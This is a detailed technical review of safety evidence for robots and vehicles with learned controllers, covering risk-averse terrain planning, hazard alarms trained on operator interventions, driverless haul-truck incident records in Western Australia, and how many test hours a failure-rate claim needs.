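A tail average can still be insensitive to rare but severe failures. For example, a 1% chance of getting stuck barely changes an average over the worst 40% of outcomes. Traction is also an incomplete measure of danger because its 0-to-1 scale cannot represent a vehicle sliding downhill faster than commanded.

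### Marking unfamiliar ground

For missing data, a second network estimates how densely the training examples cluster around a new patch of ground. It does not compare raw images. It compares the internal features that the traction network computes from heights and terrain types, since these are the features on which the prediction depends. The density p becomes a confidence score:

> g = (p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)

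where p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest densities in the training data. If these are 2 and 10 and a new patch has a density of 1, its score is −0.125. A score below zero means that the patch is less typical than anything in the training data, and the planner adds a large penalty to routes that cross it. Engineers can also set a higher threshold, which excludes more ground.

In a simulation built from data recorded in two forests, avoiding unfamiliar ground raised the success rate by up to 30%. Higher thresholds also made journeys slower.

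The hardware trials were small. A model car raced around an indoor track with artificial vegetation five times per setting. The CVaR planner with α = 0.8 finished every race and had the best times. With α = 1, the car turned too late for a shortcut because the planner relied on average grip. Values of α below 0.8 made the planner slower. Outdoors, a Spot quadruped trained on five minutes of walking data completed six trips per setting, and α = 0.9 worked best. In a separate test, among vegetation taller than it had trained on, the robot needed human help only when it did not use the unfamiliarity score.

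Cai and colleagues warn that the system depends on a separate program to recognise terrain types, which may fail when light or season changes how the ground looks. If that program labels a bog as grass, the traction model receives the features of familiar grass, so the confidence score can stay high.

### Later traversability models

Avoiding all unfamiliar ground can make a robot needlessly cautious. Cai, Queeney and colleagues (2024), in *PIETRA*, therefore combine the learned prediction with a simple physics model:

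> p = (n_phys · p_phys + n_learned · p_learned) / (n_phys + n_learned)

Here p_phys and p_learned are the two predicted distributions, and n_phys and n_learned are the weights of evidence behind them. n_learned falls when the ground is unfamiliar. If n_phys is 12 and n_learned is 120, the learned prediction counts for 91% of the result. If n_learned drops to 1, the physics model counts for 92%.

A model car trained on flat concrete and turf had to choose between tall artificial bushes, a ramp and a way around them. In 20 trials per method, the combined model failed once, the physics model alone failed four times and the EVORA method failed three times. In the EVORA failures, the car swung wide to avoid unfamiliar ground and left the arena. The difference between one failure and three could easily be chance, but the EVORA failures show that an avoidance rule can create a hazard. The physics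 model also has blind spots, since predicting less traction in taller vegetation would not help with a ditch underneath.

A program that calculates risk from an average terrain map can also miss hazards in unseen ground. *ProTrav* (Zuo, Prágr and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hollow that lidar cannot scan. Suppose the hollow is equally likely to contain a 0.4 m dip or a 0.4 m bump. The average surface is flat and looks safe, although both possible surfaces have a 0.4 m step. ProTrav instead generates many plausible surfaces, calculates slope, roughness and step height on each, and assigns the ground a risk score equal to the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. In simulation, robots using this method reached their goal in more than 90% of runs, compared with fewer than 40% for a baseline.

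*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) applied tail-risk planning to a full-size all-terrain vehicle. Its network learned from about two hours of expert driving, roughly half of the recorded data. The network predicts a range of costs for each map cell, and training adjusted these predictions until the planner's lowest-cost routes resembled the expert's.

On a snowy 1.4 km course, the version that planned for the bad tail of its predicted outcomes needed one human intervention and had no collisions. The same network without tail planning had two collisions, a version with a different cost formula had one, and a simpler network needed four interventions. The paper's headline figure of "80% fewer navigation errors" is therefore based on only a few events. The version with tail planning also steered around traffic cones, which did not appear in the training data, while the version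 without it planned a route through them.

This system's program makes the planner more cautious when the vehicle is moving fast and less cautious when it is moving slowly, to keep it from getting stuck. This can be a problem on a hillside, where a vehicle that has stopped because the ground ahead is dangerous would gradually become more willing to drive onto it. Developers could prevent this by setting a minimum level of caution.

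### Giving a walking policy its own uncertainty

In these vehicles, a programmed planner decides how to respond to uncertainty. *Learning a Risk-Averse Locomotion Policy from Uncertainty Estimates* (Brunner, Miki and colleagues, 2024) leaves that decision to a learned controller. It starts from the teacher-student method that produced ANYmal's hiking policy. A student that copies a teacher with perfect terrain information learns to act as if its own information were reliable, so it keeps walking normally when its terrain map is mostly noise.

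The new policy reconstructs the terrain from its sensor readings and estimates how wrong the reconstruction may be. Both estimates are trained in simulation, where the true terrain is known. Several networks each reconstruct the terrain repeatedly, with some units switched off in each run. The total variance is the variance between these reconstructions, which reflects missing training data, plus the average variance the networks predict, which reflects noisy readings. If three reconstructions put the ground at −0.1, 0 and 0.1 m, each with a predicted standard deviation of 0.1 m, the combined standard deviation is about 0.13 m.

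The policy receives this uncertainty as an input and learns how to respond to it in a final round of reinforcement learning. The simulated terrain included ground that the robot could not cross, so that careless movement had consequences. The trained robot slowed down, took smaller steps or backed away from uncertain areas. A policy that had only copied the teacher did not learn this caution, while one without explicit uncertainty estimates did, but needed noisier readings before it avoided an area.

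On a real ANYmal standing on a box, the policy did not follow a command to step over an edge that its cameras could not see past. With tape over the front camera, it did not walk forwards until the side cameras had covered the ground. Brunner and colleagues give no success rates for the hardware. The policy learned this caution, so engineers must test it like any other trained behaviour. A robot that does not move on command can also be a hazard, for instance if an operator is trying to get it out of the way of a vehicle.

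### Unfamiliar ground is not always dangerous

Novelty and danger are different properties. A freshly gravelled track may look unlike anything in the training data and still be the safest route on the hillside. A grassy bank that the survey vehicle has crossed many times may tip it over at a higher speed or a different approach angle. The physics model in *PIETRA* helps with the gravel because the robot no longer has to avoid unfamiliar ground. It is little help with the bank, since *PIETRA* still relies on the learned prediction where the ground is familiar.

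In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) tested, among other methods, an alarm that measures how much the camera view differs from normal driving. It detected 20 of 50 hazardous events at a site where bushes and tree trunks blocked the way. At four other sites, where the path mostly looked drivable and the danger came from side slopes and banks, it detected 4 of 92.

Their own alarm learns from occasions when a person took control. Such interventions are much more common in field logs than rollovers, but the logs can't show whether or when the vehicle would have failed if the person had not intervened.

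### Placing the label before the intervention

A person who takes over has usually watched the situation worsen for some time. If a developer labels the moment of intervention as the start of danger, the alarm learns to recognise a vehicle that is already in serious danger. Kang and Seo instead label the *perception onset*, the first moment at which continuing on the planned path would lead into the hazard. Three people marked this moment in each video, and the median became the label.

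The training data contained 163 onsets and 329 minutes of normal driving by a wheeled robot. The learned policy NoMaD chose the robot's path, and the alarm ran alongside it without changing NoMaD's commands. The alarm uses the camera image, the robot's speed and the curvature of the planned path. Speed and curvature matter because a bank that is safe to drive slowly in a straight line may not be safe in a fast turn.

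Twice a second, the network looks four seconds ahead in eight intervals of half a second. For each interval it estimates the probability that the onset falls there, given that it has not come earlier. If the labelled onset is 1.2 s away, training marks the first two intervals as "not yet" and the third as the onset, and ignores the rest. Uneventful driving is useful as well, because all eight intervals are then "not yet". Statisticians call this survival analysis. The eight probabilities combine into one score:

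> s = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₈)

If each probability is 0.05, s is 0.34. Training gives rare onsets extra weight, so s ranks moments by danger but is not a true probability.

The same network detected 85 of 142 test events when trained on the onset, but only 34 when trained on the intervention. Training on the later label made the network give extreme scores, even when it occasionally mistook normal ground for a hazard. A few of these mistakes used up the permitted number of false alarms.

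### How the alarm accumulates evidence

A single high score may come from a shadow or a clump of grass, whereas a real hazard usually raises the score for several seconds. The alarm therefore keeps a cumulative sum, known as CUSUM:

> Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here k is 3, and z is how many standard deviations the score is above the median for normal driving at that site. The standard deviation is calculated in a way that outliers hardly affect. When C reaches a threshold h, the alarm sounds and C resets to zero.

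Suppose h is 6. A single score of z = 7 raises C to 4, and if the next scores are 0, C falls to 1 and then to 0 without an alarm. Three scores of 5 in a row raise C to 2, 4 and 6, and the alarm sounds one second after the first of them. On the same scores, an alarm that reacted to single values detected 53 events, compared with 85 for the alarm based on C.

Engineers set the alarm threshold h separately for each site, using the first two minutes of normal driving and a target of at most ten false alarms per hour. One false alarm in two minutes is a rate of 30 per hour, so h has to be high enough that none occur in that time. Two minutes without a false alarm are weak evidence about the false alarm rate for the rest of the day, particularly if rain or low sun arrives later.

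### Detections, warning time and false alarms

The researchers tested the alarm at five sites it had not been trained on. NoMaD drove the robot at the first two, and a person drove it by remote control at the other three.

| Site | Driver | Events | Detected | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | NoMaD | 11 | 4 | 7.9 |
| II | NoMaD | 50 | 40 | 9.8 |
| III | Person | 28 | 16 | 12.9 |
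| IV | Person | 13 | 4 | 12.2 |
| V | Person | 40 | 21 | 7.3 |

In total, the alarm detected 85 of 142 events (60%). The best of nine other methods, which the researchers had to adapt to this task, detected 26. At the sites with a human driver, the researchers also gave the alarm the path the robot later took, which an alarm in real use would not have. The first two sites are therefore the fairer test for a learned controller, and the alarm detected 44 of 61 events there.

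The median alarm came 3.7 s after the labelled onset. In 64 events (45%), the alarm came more than two seconds before the person intervened. The survey vehicle needs 2.2 s to stop from 2 m/s if it brakes at 1 m/s² after a 0.2 s delay, so in more than half of the events it would probably still have been moving when the person intervened. The alarm may still have been early enough in those events, because people intervene before the failure itself.

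The alarm misses some hazards at any threshold. At the three sites with a human driver, detection levelled off at about 60%, even when more false alarms were permitted. Kang and Seo suggest that the training data contained too few hazards of the types it missed. The low camera also cannot see a ditch behind a crest. *GAFT* (2026), which trained a hazard classifier on verified failures in a forest, found the same dependence on training examples. Ordinary training on labelled images fitted one type of hazard but transferred poorly to the other. A special training method improved the transfer, but the test covered only those two types and used recorded images.

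### Missed hazards and needless stops

The false alarm rates in the table correspond to about 32 false alarms in 205 minutes of normal driving. There were also 85 correct alarms, so roughly three in four alarms were correct. That proportion is high because the test sites had many hazards.

Suppose the survey vehicle meets one hazard in ten hours of work and its alarm performs at about the same rates. It would raise about 100 false alarms and have a 60% chance of detecting the hazard, or about 170 false alarms for each true one. If each false alarm stops the vehicle for 30 seconds, it loses 50 minutes. After dismissing a hundred false alarms, an operator may well dismiss a true one too.

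A higher alarm threshold reduces the stops but misses more hazards. At the three sites with a human driver, the alarm detected about 30% of events at 6 false alarms per hour and 51% at about 10. If the survey vehicle meets one hazard every ten hours, the lower threshold would add about 40 stops in that time and raise the chance of detecting the hazard by 21 percentage points. Each additional hazard detected would therefore require about 190 extra stops, or 1.6 hours spent stopped. The lower threshold saves time if a missed hazard means spending four hours freeing a stuck vehicle. If hazards occur only once in 100 hours, the time spent stopped rises to 16 hours per additional detection, and the higher threshold saves time. As with the soil allowance, this comparison does not apply above a footpath, where a missed hazard could injure people.

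The response to an alarm affects this trade-off as much as the threshold does. Slowing to 0.5 m/s delays the robot less than stopping and is less likely to start a slide on wet ground. CUSP only raises the alarm and leaves the response to the operator or the navigation program.

False alarm rates can also rise when an alarm moves from simulation to hardware. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes a robot that guides a wire through blood vessels. Its failure alarm detected at least 99.3% of failures in simulation. In physical models of vessels, the predicted risk often crossed the warning threshold during successful runs too. Blood vessels are very different from rough terrain, but developers who tune an off-road alarm in a simulator have reason to expect the same problem.

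### When the human judgment is wrong

Kang and Seo used human judgments to label both the training and test data. The 60% therefore measures how often the alarm agreed with people, not how many accidents it would have prevented.

An overcautious operator may take over before the robot reaches a bank it could have climbed. The log doesn't show what would have happened without the intervention, so nobody can show that it was unnecessary, and the alarm learns to warn at similar banks. Missing a hazard is more dangerous. If the robot happens to get across a hollow covered by a crust of soil and nobody notices the hollow, the recording counts as normal driving and teaches the network to give such ground a low risk score.

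The people who marked the onsets also knew that an intervention followed, so they may have seen danger earlier than a live observer would. Taking the median of three marks limits the effect of one unusual judgment but not of an error that all three share.

The researchers counted an onset in training only if the robot's tilt rose clearly above its normal range in the four seconds before it, which excluded 49 of the 163 onsets. With this physical check, the alarm detected 85 events, compared with 45 when all onsets had equal weight. Three other weighting formulas gave between 41 and 62, so the result depends heavily on one design choice. The researchers fixed the settings using only the training sites, but the gain at a new site could still be much smaller. The check can also only remove doubtful labels, not add hazards that everyone overlooked.

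Kang and Seo count an intervention as an event only if the hazard threatened the robot, so the labels leave out dangers to people nearby. If an operator stops the vehicle to protect a walker, the alarm does not learn from it. The survey vehicle would therefore need a separate system to protect people.

A team can test some of the observers' judgments by letting the vehicle continue slowly past the point where they would have intervened, on closed ground with a roll cage and nobody nearby, and recording what happens. Rollover and sinkage monitors should also run alongside the learned alarm. Their limits come from measurements of the vehicle and soil, so observers' mistakes do not affect them.

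## What incident records and tests can show

Margins, filters and alarms depend on assumptions about grip, soil, sensors and people, and some errors in those assumptions appear only after machines have worked outdoors for a long time. Western Australia has unusually detailed records of such errors from driverless haul trucks, which can weigh 400 tonnes and carry ore and waste rock around open-pit mines. These trucks are largely programmed and run on prepared roads, so the records apply only in part to learned controllers on rough ground.

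### 998 incidents at one mine

*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) analyses 998 truck incidents at a mine that changed from manned to driverless trucks between the 2014 and 2018 financial years. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) identifies the site as BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine.

| | Manned trucks | Driverless trucks |
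|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million truck hours | 968 | 866 |
| Truck hours implied by these figures | 585,000 | 499,000 |
| Injuries to drivers or technicians | 136 | 3 |
| Incidents linked to road conditions | 32 | 116 |
| Most common hazard | Driver unaware of the situation | Road conditions |

The driverless trucks had an 11% lower incident rate, but chance could explain this. If the incidents were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 21% lower to 1% higher. But one rainstorm can cause several slides, so the real uncertainty is larger.

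The published figures also conflict. The overall rate for both fleets is 921 incidents per million hours, yet the yearly rates for the site range from 51 to 858. An average over the whole period cannot exceed the highest yearly rate, so some of the counts or hours must be wrong or cover different things. The reported yearly rate fell by 91% between 2014 and 2018. Better trucks or roads could have caused this, but so could staff reporting fewer minor events.

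The two fleets had such different kinds of incidents that comparing their totals means little. The largest group for manned trucks was injuries to drivers, mostly to the back, shoulders and neck. Driverless trucks avoid these injuries however well or badly they drive, because nobody is in the cab. The largest group for driverless trucks, with 190 incidents, was "lane breaches", in which a truck drifted out of the path its computer had assigned. A manned truck has no such path, so the database would probably not include a case where a driver drifted equally far. In another 135 driverless incidents, the system detected a possible collision with another machine, and these detections could be counted as successes.

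The figures for road-condition incidents are more informative. Per hour driven, the driverless trucks had about four times as many of these incidents as the manned trucks. A driver can see rain, slow down and warn others by radio. According to Pascoe and colleagues, the driverless trucks could not detect wet roads and relied on traction control and on people to set lower speed limits. Two of their precautions also caused slides on wet ground. The trucks stopped immediately when they lost the wireless network, and at first they braked abruptly from 60 to 20 km/h at the edge of a slow zone.

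### How far the record applies to learned controllers

Hexagon, a mining technology supplier, says in North American Mining's *Issues in collision avoidance* (2025) that many existing driverless haulage systems are rules-based and move trucks along defined routes. At Jimblebar, the trucks followed assigned lanes on a surveyed map, and a central system gave each truck exclusive use of a section of road. Crews also graded and watered the roads. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite well-designed and well-maintained roads as a key safety requirement for these trucks.

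A rate of 866 incidents per million hours therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a learned controller would fail on a hillside. The record also cannot contain failures that come from training, such as a policy that treats a bramble thicket as ground. Lessons about how a vehicle loses grip, how people misunderstand what a machine is about to do, and how a fallback can cause harm do apply to learned controllers, and individual incidents show them better than the totals do.

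### A missing speed limit for sudden rain

In March 2019, an unloaded driverless truck at Jimblebar lost traction in heavy rain and slid into the path of a loaded one. The trucks were travelling at about 14 and 27 km/h when they collided, and nobody was nearby. BHP had not applied its speed restrictions because the rain came suddenly, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*.

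Wet roads were a known hazard, but BHP's procedure for them depended on a person noticing the rain and entering a lower speed in time. The envelope had no automatic limit for wet roads. The state's mines regulator ordered the mine to keep adequate controls in place until the regulator finished its investigation. Mining Technology reported that the state's code of practice made only a general statement about suspending work in adverse weather. Neither report gives a new speed limit.

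A team could derive a friction coefficient from the record of an earlier incident. In 2017, a driverless truck was descending a 7-degree ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost grip on a surface that was probably overwatered. It had slowed to 9 km/h when emergency braking began, and it took four more seconds to stop. The braking formula from the section on margins gives a friction coefficient of about 0.19 for those four seconds. The truck came to rest against a bank of earth, which may have helped to stop it, so the true value could be lower.

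A truck on this ramp needs 32 m to stop from 47 km/h at a friction coefficient of 0.4, and 130 m at 0.19. It could stop within 32 m on the wet surface only if it travelled at 23 km/h or less. The team could apply that limit automatically whenever a rain gauge or wheel-slip measurement passed a threshold, or after a water truck had driven along the ramp.

An engineering analysis found that the truck in the 2017 slide had "operated as designed". Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* that emergency braking may not have been the best response once the truck was already sliding. A lower speed limit would not fix that problem with using emergency braking as the fallback.

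The same grip limits apply to a vehicle with a learned controller. A learned driving policy might slow down on wet ground by itself, but only if its training included wet ground and its sensors picked up some sign of it. Developers would have to test this before relying on it, and should keep the automatic limit in any case.

### A turn that existed only in the software

During a night shift in 2014, a control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at a junction and loop round to an excavator. A manned water cart was approaching from the opposite direction. The junction existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The water cart's driver noticed the truck's turn too late and suffered minor injuries in the collision. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* adds that the truck, at about 40 km/h, could not respond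 in time to avoid the cart.

The missing hazard was a route that the people nearby could not see. The cart had a screen that showed the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck would go. One of the causes WorkSafe Western Australia lists is poor procedures for changing roads in the control system. This suggests that no one should release a new route to the trucks until someone has marked it on the ground and told the drivers. Pascoe and colleagues write that, after the collision, the industry also introduced software that predicts when another vehicle is heading for a truck's route, so that the truck can slow down earlier.

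Such conflicts are common. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 18 reports to the regulator in which a manned vehicle entered a driverless truck's path, and seven of these incidents ended in a collision. Screens may not fully solve the problem. In one near miss, a driver lost track of the surroundings while looking at the screen mounted between the front seats.

This hazard is probably worse with a learned controller on public land. Walkers have no screen on which to see a planned route, and a policy that outputs only speed and turning rate has no such route to display. The survey vehicle's envelope could instead require it to drive slowly and avoid sudden turns near people. An indicator light linked to the turning command would help a little, but would come on only as the turn began.

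### Stopped trucks that drove off

*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from Western Australia's mines regulator, DMIRS, describes two driverless trucks that stopped after a communications trailer failed. Staff assumed the trucks had lost their connection and sent two operators to drive them away. The trucks had actually stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection. The control system had placed a virtual safety zone around those vehicles, which held the trucks in place.

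Staff then deactivated the disconnected vehicles in the control system, which removed the zone. The trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command just as the operators were about to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way as the truck drove past.

No component malfunctioned after the trailer failed. The trucks were in "exception mode", in which they wait for a problem to clear, rather than "suspended" mode, in which people may approach them. Indicator lights showed the mode, but the operators did not notice them, and the trucks did not detect a person about to board.

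The safety rules did not cover the hazard of a stationary truck that could restart without a new command from anyone nearby. DMIRS required mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make these states recognisable on site. Mines also had to review boarding procedures and training, and assess the risks of letting staff override safety controls.

This lesson applies almost unchanged to machines with learned controllers, because a separate program usually handles stopping and restarting. If the survey vehicle stops with a wheel in a hole, a passer-by may approach to look at it or try to push it free. The vehicle should then stay still until an operator has checked that nobody is close, even if the fault that stopped it has cleared. A quadruped lying on a path needs the same rule, since it can knock over a bystander when it stands up.

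### What the records leave out

The number of incidents on record depends heavily on which events must be reported. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents involving driverless haul trucks in the Western Australian regulator's database for January 2010 to May 2021, ten of them caused by loss of traction. The Jimblebar mine alone recorded 432 incidents involving driverless trucks in less than half that time, because its database also included events too minor to report to the regulator.

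The mining company Rio Tinto reported about 0.27 near-miss collisions per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its manned ones. The tenfold difference is encouraging, but most of its driverless trucks work in Australia, so differences between countries and mines may explain part of it. Jimblebar's rates are about 350 times higher than Rio Tinto's for manned trucks and about 3,200 times higher for driverless ones, but they cover every type of truck incident, so comparing the two sets of rates doesn't show which company's trucks are safer.

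Safety records can miss incidents that are filed under another category or never reported. The Jimblebar researcher found that known truck incidents were missing from the site's health and safety records. Many driverless incidents were filed under "financial" impacts, presumably because damage to a truck with nobody inside was seen as a cost rather than a danger. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a light vehicle that drove through a junction less than 10 m from a driverless truck. The driver did not report the near miss, and it was discovered only through recordings from the truck.

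Calculating an incident rate also requires exposure data (the hours or distance driven), which the regulator's incident summaries do not include. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* reports that 78 driverless trucks at the Roy Hill mine have travelled more than 12.1 million km, but it does not report how many incidents they had.

There is even less evidence from outside Australia. Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for detailed incident data internationally but obtained them only from Australian authorities. They also searched 91,957 reports from American mines between 2010 and 2020 and found none that involved automated mining equipment. The doctoral thesis *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020) describes itself as the first study of its kind.

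In 2019, a semi-automated bulldozer moving loose rock at the Wilpinjong coal mine in Australia reversed into a manned excavator and pushed it about 1.5 m sideways. The bulldozer then hit the excavator repeatedly as it kept driving toward its programmed position, and stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact. No collision-avoidance system was in operation, and the supervisor was busy with a fault on another bulldozer. The bulldozer lacked a rule to stop when it did not move as commanded. A learned driving policy needs the same check, because it may also apply more power when it meets an obstacle it cannot identify.

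All these records come from mining, and none covers a learned controller. The evidence in earlier sections for learned legged robots and off-road vehicles comes from trials, such as 12 runs past barrels or 50 runs on an oily floor. It includes no incident logs from routine work that also record operating hours, and neither does the evidence for farm and military machines. Operators may keep such logs privately, but a developer cannot base a public safety claim on them.

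### How many hours a safety claim needs

Without an incident record for similar machines, a developer has to rely on the machine's own hours. If failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of having none in n hours is:

> P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

If a machine fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it works n hours without a failure drops to 5% when λn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To claim fewer than one failure per 100,000 hours with that confidence, they need about 300,000 hours without a failure.

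A survey vehicle that works 2,000 hours a year would take 150 years to log 300,000 hours. Haight and Burgess-Limerick put the number of driverless haul trucks worldwide at 1,070 in 2022, and together these could log the same total in 12 days of continuous work. But their combined hours would support a single claim only if the trucks ran the same software in similar conditions.

One failure raises the required test time to about 474,000 hours, and two raise it to about 630,000. A team must also define what counts as a failure before testing starts. Otherwise, it may be tempted to reclassify a rollover as a "test event" to avoid counting it.

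The Jimblebar tables list no deaths in either fleet. If the hours are correct, this supports a death rate below about 6 per million hours for the driverless trucks and below about 5 for the manned ones. Even a million truck hours therefore cannot show which fleet has the lower death rate.

The calculation also assumes that the hours are representative. Suppose a vehicle completes its 300,000 hours without a failure, but only 5% of them are in rain. Those 15,000 hours support a claim of less than one failure per 5,000 hours in rain, which is 20 times weaker than the overall claim. A year of driving in a dry region would not support any claim about rain.

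Under-reporting weakens the evidence that a clean record gives of a low failure rate. If each failure has only a 50% chance of being recorded, the upper bound on the rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Human intervention has a similar effect, because when an operator takes over and prevents a rollover, the log shows no failure for that hour. That hour is evidence about the vehicle and operator together, so it doesn't show how safe the vehicle is without the operator.

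### Whether hours count after retraining

A retrained policy can fail in places where the previous version did not. For failures that depend on the policy, the safest approach is to restart the count of operating hours after each retraining. Suppose a company has 100 vehicles that each work eight hours a day, and it retrains their shared policy every month. Each version then logs 24,000 hours, so even a month without failures only supports the claim that the failure rate is below one in 8,000 hours. The company would have to run the same policy for more than a year without a failure to support a claim of less than one in 100,000 hours.

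Operating hours from before the retraining still count as evidence about parts that did not change, such as the brakes, the lidar mount and the restart program, provided the new policy uses them in roughly the same way. A policy that brakes harder may wear out brakes that lasted well under its predecessor. Similarly, an unchanged safety filter's record is less relevant if the new policy drives close to the filter's limits more often.

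Developers can reasonably keep counting some earlier experience after a small update if they can show that the behaviour is nearly the same. They can feed old sensor recordings to both versions and compare the commands. The earlier driving is still informative where the commands match, but a recording cannot show what would have happened after they differ, because the vehicle would have moved to a different place and its sensors would have recorded something else.

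Programmed machines have this problem too. The haul trucks received new software between 2014 and 2018, including software to predict other vehicles' paths, so the rate of 866 is an average over several versions. But an engineer can often read the changed code and judge which earlier hours it affects, whereas retraining can change a network's response to any input.

### Testing where a legged robot falls

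Tests can produce evidence faster than routine work because engineers choose the conditions. *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for mapping the conditions in which a legged robot stays upright. The method treats the controller as a black box, so it works for both learned and programmed controllers.

The team first chooses two or three conditions, such as the robot's present speed and a newly commanded speed, and divides them into a grid, for example in steps of 0.2 m/s. A program then searches for the safe part of the grid:

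1. It starts with a candidate set that contains most or all of the grid points.
2. It picks a point at random and runs a test of up to 10 seconds from there.
3. If the robot falls, the program removes the points that led to the fall, including those that earlier runs connect to it. It then tests nearby points next.
4. If the robot stays upright but reaches a state outside the candidate set, the program adds that state.
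5. After either kind of change, the program starts counting safe runs from zero. It stops after N safe runs in a row.

The required number of runs is:

> N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

Here ε is the highest acceptable chance of a fall per run, and 1 − β is the confidence level. With ε = 0.02 and β = 0.001, N is 342. With β = 0.05 and a small ε, N is about 3/ε, which is the rule for failure-free hours applied to runs.

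After 342 safe runs in a row, the team can state with 99.9% confidence that a run from a random point in the set has at most a 2% chance of ending in a fall. This is a weak guarantee for a robot in daily use. An hour contains 360 ten-second runs, so a robot that repeated these manoeuvres continuously could fall about seven times an hour within this limit. Gathering evidence that it falls no more than once per 100,000 hours would again take hundreds of thousands of hours of testing.

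The theorem also applies to one fixed set, but the program may try many sets before one passes. If it tries 100, the chance that an unsafe set passes could be as high as 100 × 0.1%, or 10%. The tests also start only from grid points, and a robot's behaviour can change sharply between them. In an example from Weng and colleagues, a robot withstood repeated pushes in at least 100 trials each at −0.2, 0 and 0.4 m/s but fell in two of five trials at 0.2 m/s. A grid with steps of 0.4 m/s could have missed these falls.

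### What the tests found

The method is more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving a low failure rate. Weng and colleagues applied it to six controllers, four of them learned, on three simulated two-legged robots. On average, testing one learned controller took 619 runs, of which 116 ended in a fall or failed to start properly. Five repetitions with different random choices produced the same safe set at the chosen confidence level.

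Several test results would be hard to guess from a demonstration. One learned controller could speed up safely to 1.5 m/s but fell easily when commanded to slow abruptly from 1.5 to 0.2 m/s. Two programmed controllers would have looked equivalent on a single safety score because their safe sets were similar in size, but one coped well with sudden acceleration and the other with sudden braking.

Another learned controller fell when the commanded speed switched between high and low at intermediate frequencies. It stayed upright when the command switched slowly, because it had time to follow, and when the command switched very fast, because it hardly reacted. To cover this hazard, an envelope would need to limit how often the commanded speed may change, as well as the speed itself. The survey robot's planner could easily switch the command at these frequencies if it kept changing its estimate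 of a slope.

The same method showed that one learned controller withstood pushes from the left better than pushes from the right at 0.2 m/s, and the reverse at 0.4 m/s. The cause seems to be a sideways drift of less than 5 cm in ten seconds, which changed direction with speed. A test team that pushed the robot from only one side, assuming it was symmetrical, would have set the limit too high.

On slopes, a learned controller for the humanoid robot Digit was safe in every condition where a programmed one was, and in some others. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two types, but it covers only evenly sloping ground without rocks, holes or soft soil.

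Adding such conditions requires much more testing because each one multiplies the number of grid points. Weng and colleagues instead treat friction as part of the random variation, which they assume follows an unknown but fixed distribution. If rain changes that distribution, the guarantee no longer holds and the team has to repeat the tests.

### What simulation adds and distorts

Simulation makes testing on this scale practical because simulated falls don't damage robots. If 4,096 simulated robots run at once, as in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, they complete 300,000 hours of testing in about three days, even at real-time speed. Engineers can also repeat a fall from the same starting state and change one condition at a time to find its cause.

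But those hours are evidence only about the simulated world. If every road in a simulator has a friction coefficient of at least 0.4, a haul truck could drive there for a million hours without the kind of slide that happened at Jimblebar. The total failure rate is the rate from causes the simulator represents plus the rate from causes it leaves out. More simulated hours reduce uncertainty only about the first rate.

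Weng and colleagues criticise formal proofs because a proof is only as good as its model of the robot. The same objection applies to their own results, since they ran every test in a simulator. That simulator was also the main one used to develop the controllers, so the tests included no distribution shift. A policy that had learned to exploit an error in the simulated ground, as ANYmal's policy did with slanted stair risers, would have passed.

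There is some evidence that the simulated weaknesses are real. The manufacturer's controller on a physical Digit had a similar problem with changing speed commands, and moving the joystick back and forth could make the robot fall. A later software update seems to have fixed this. Because this controller was different from the simulated one, its problem is evidence that this type of hazard occurs on real robots, but it doesn't confirm the limits found in simulation.

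A team can check a simulator by running the same tests on the real robot. Suppose the simulator predicts a fall in 1% of runs at a certain speed. If the real robot falls in five of 20 runs, the prediction is almost certainly wrong. If it doesn't fall in any of the 20, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, as with the drone's 20 baseline flights. A few hardware tests can therefore reveal large errors in a simulator, but they can't show that it is accurate enough to support claims about rare failures.

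Those few tests are most valuable near the limits that the simulator predicts. The survey vehicle's developers could simulate braking at thousands of combinations of slope, speed and friction, then test the real vehicle at a dozen points where the simulated vehicle only just stops. If the real vehicle consistently needs 20% more distance than predicted, they can correct the model and lower the speed limits. They should run some of these tests on wet ground, where the haul trucks' calculated stopping distances failed, and keep the slope below empty.

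## Controllers that go on learning after release

The tests in a safety argument apply to one version of a learned controller, with one set of network weights. If further training changes the weights, engineers can keep some of the argument but have to redo the rest. How much they can keep depends on whether the weights stay fixed after release, change at the factory between updates, or change on the robot while it operates.

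### What survives a change of policy

Evidence is easiest to collect for a frozen policy, because its weights stay the same and every hour of operation adds to the same record. In *ReLoco* (2026), the humanoid robot Tiangong 3.0 walked and ran outdoors on random commands for about ten minutes in total without falling, using a policy trained in simulation with no further tuning. With so little testing, the true rate could still be as high as 18 falls an hour at 95% confidence, but later hours can be added to those ten minutes. The machine and the ground can still change, for example when tyres wear smooth.

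Retraining at the factory can change a controller a lot at once. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) further trained a general walking policy for humanoid robots to produce three specialised policies, for stairs, platforms and running. The extra training for stairs and platforms used only speeds of 0.45 to 0.55 m/s. This training took place before deployment, but a company could release the same kind of change as an update. The company's earlier tests of the general policy on stairs at 1 m/s would then be weak evidence about the stair policy. It would also have to test switching between policies, which would be a new possible cause of falls.

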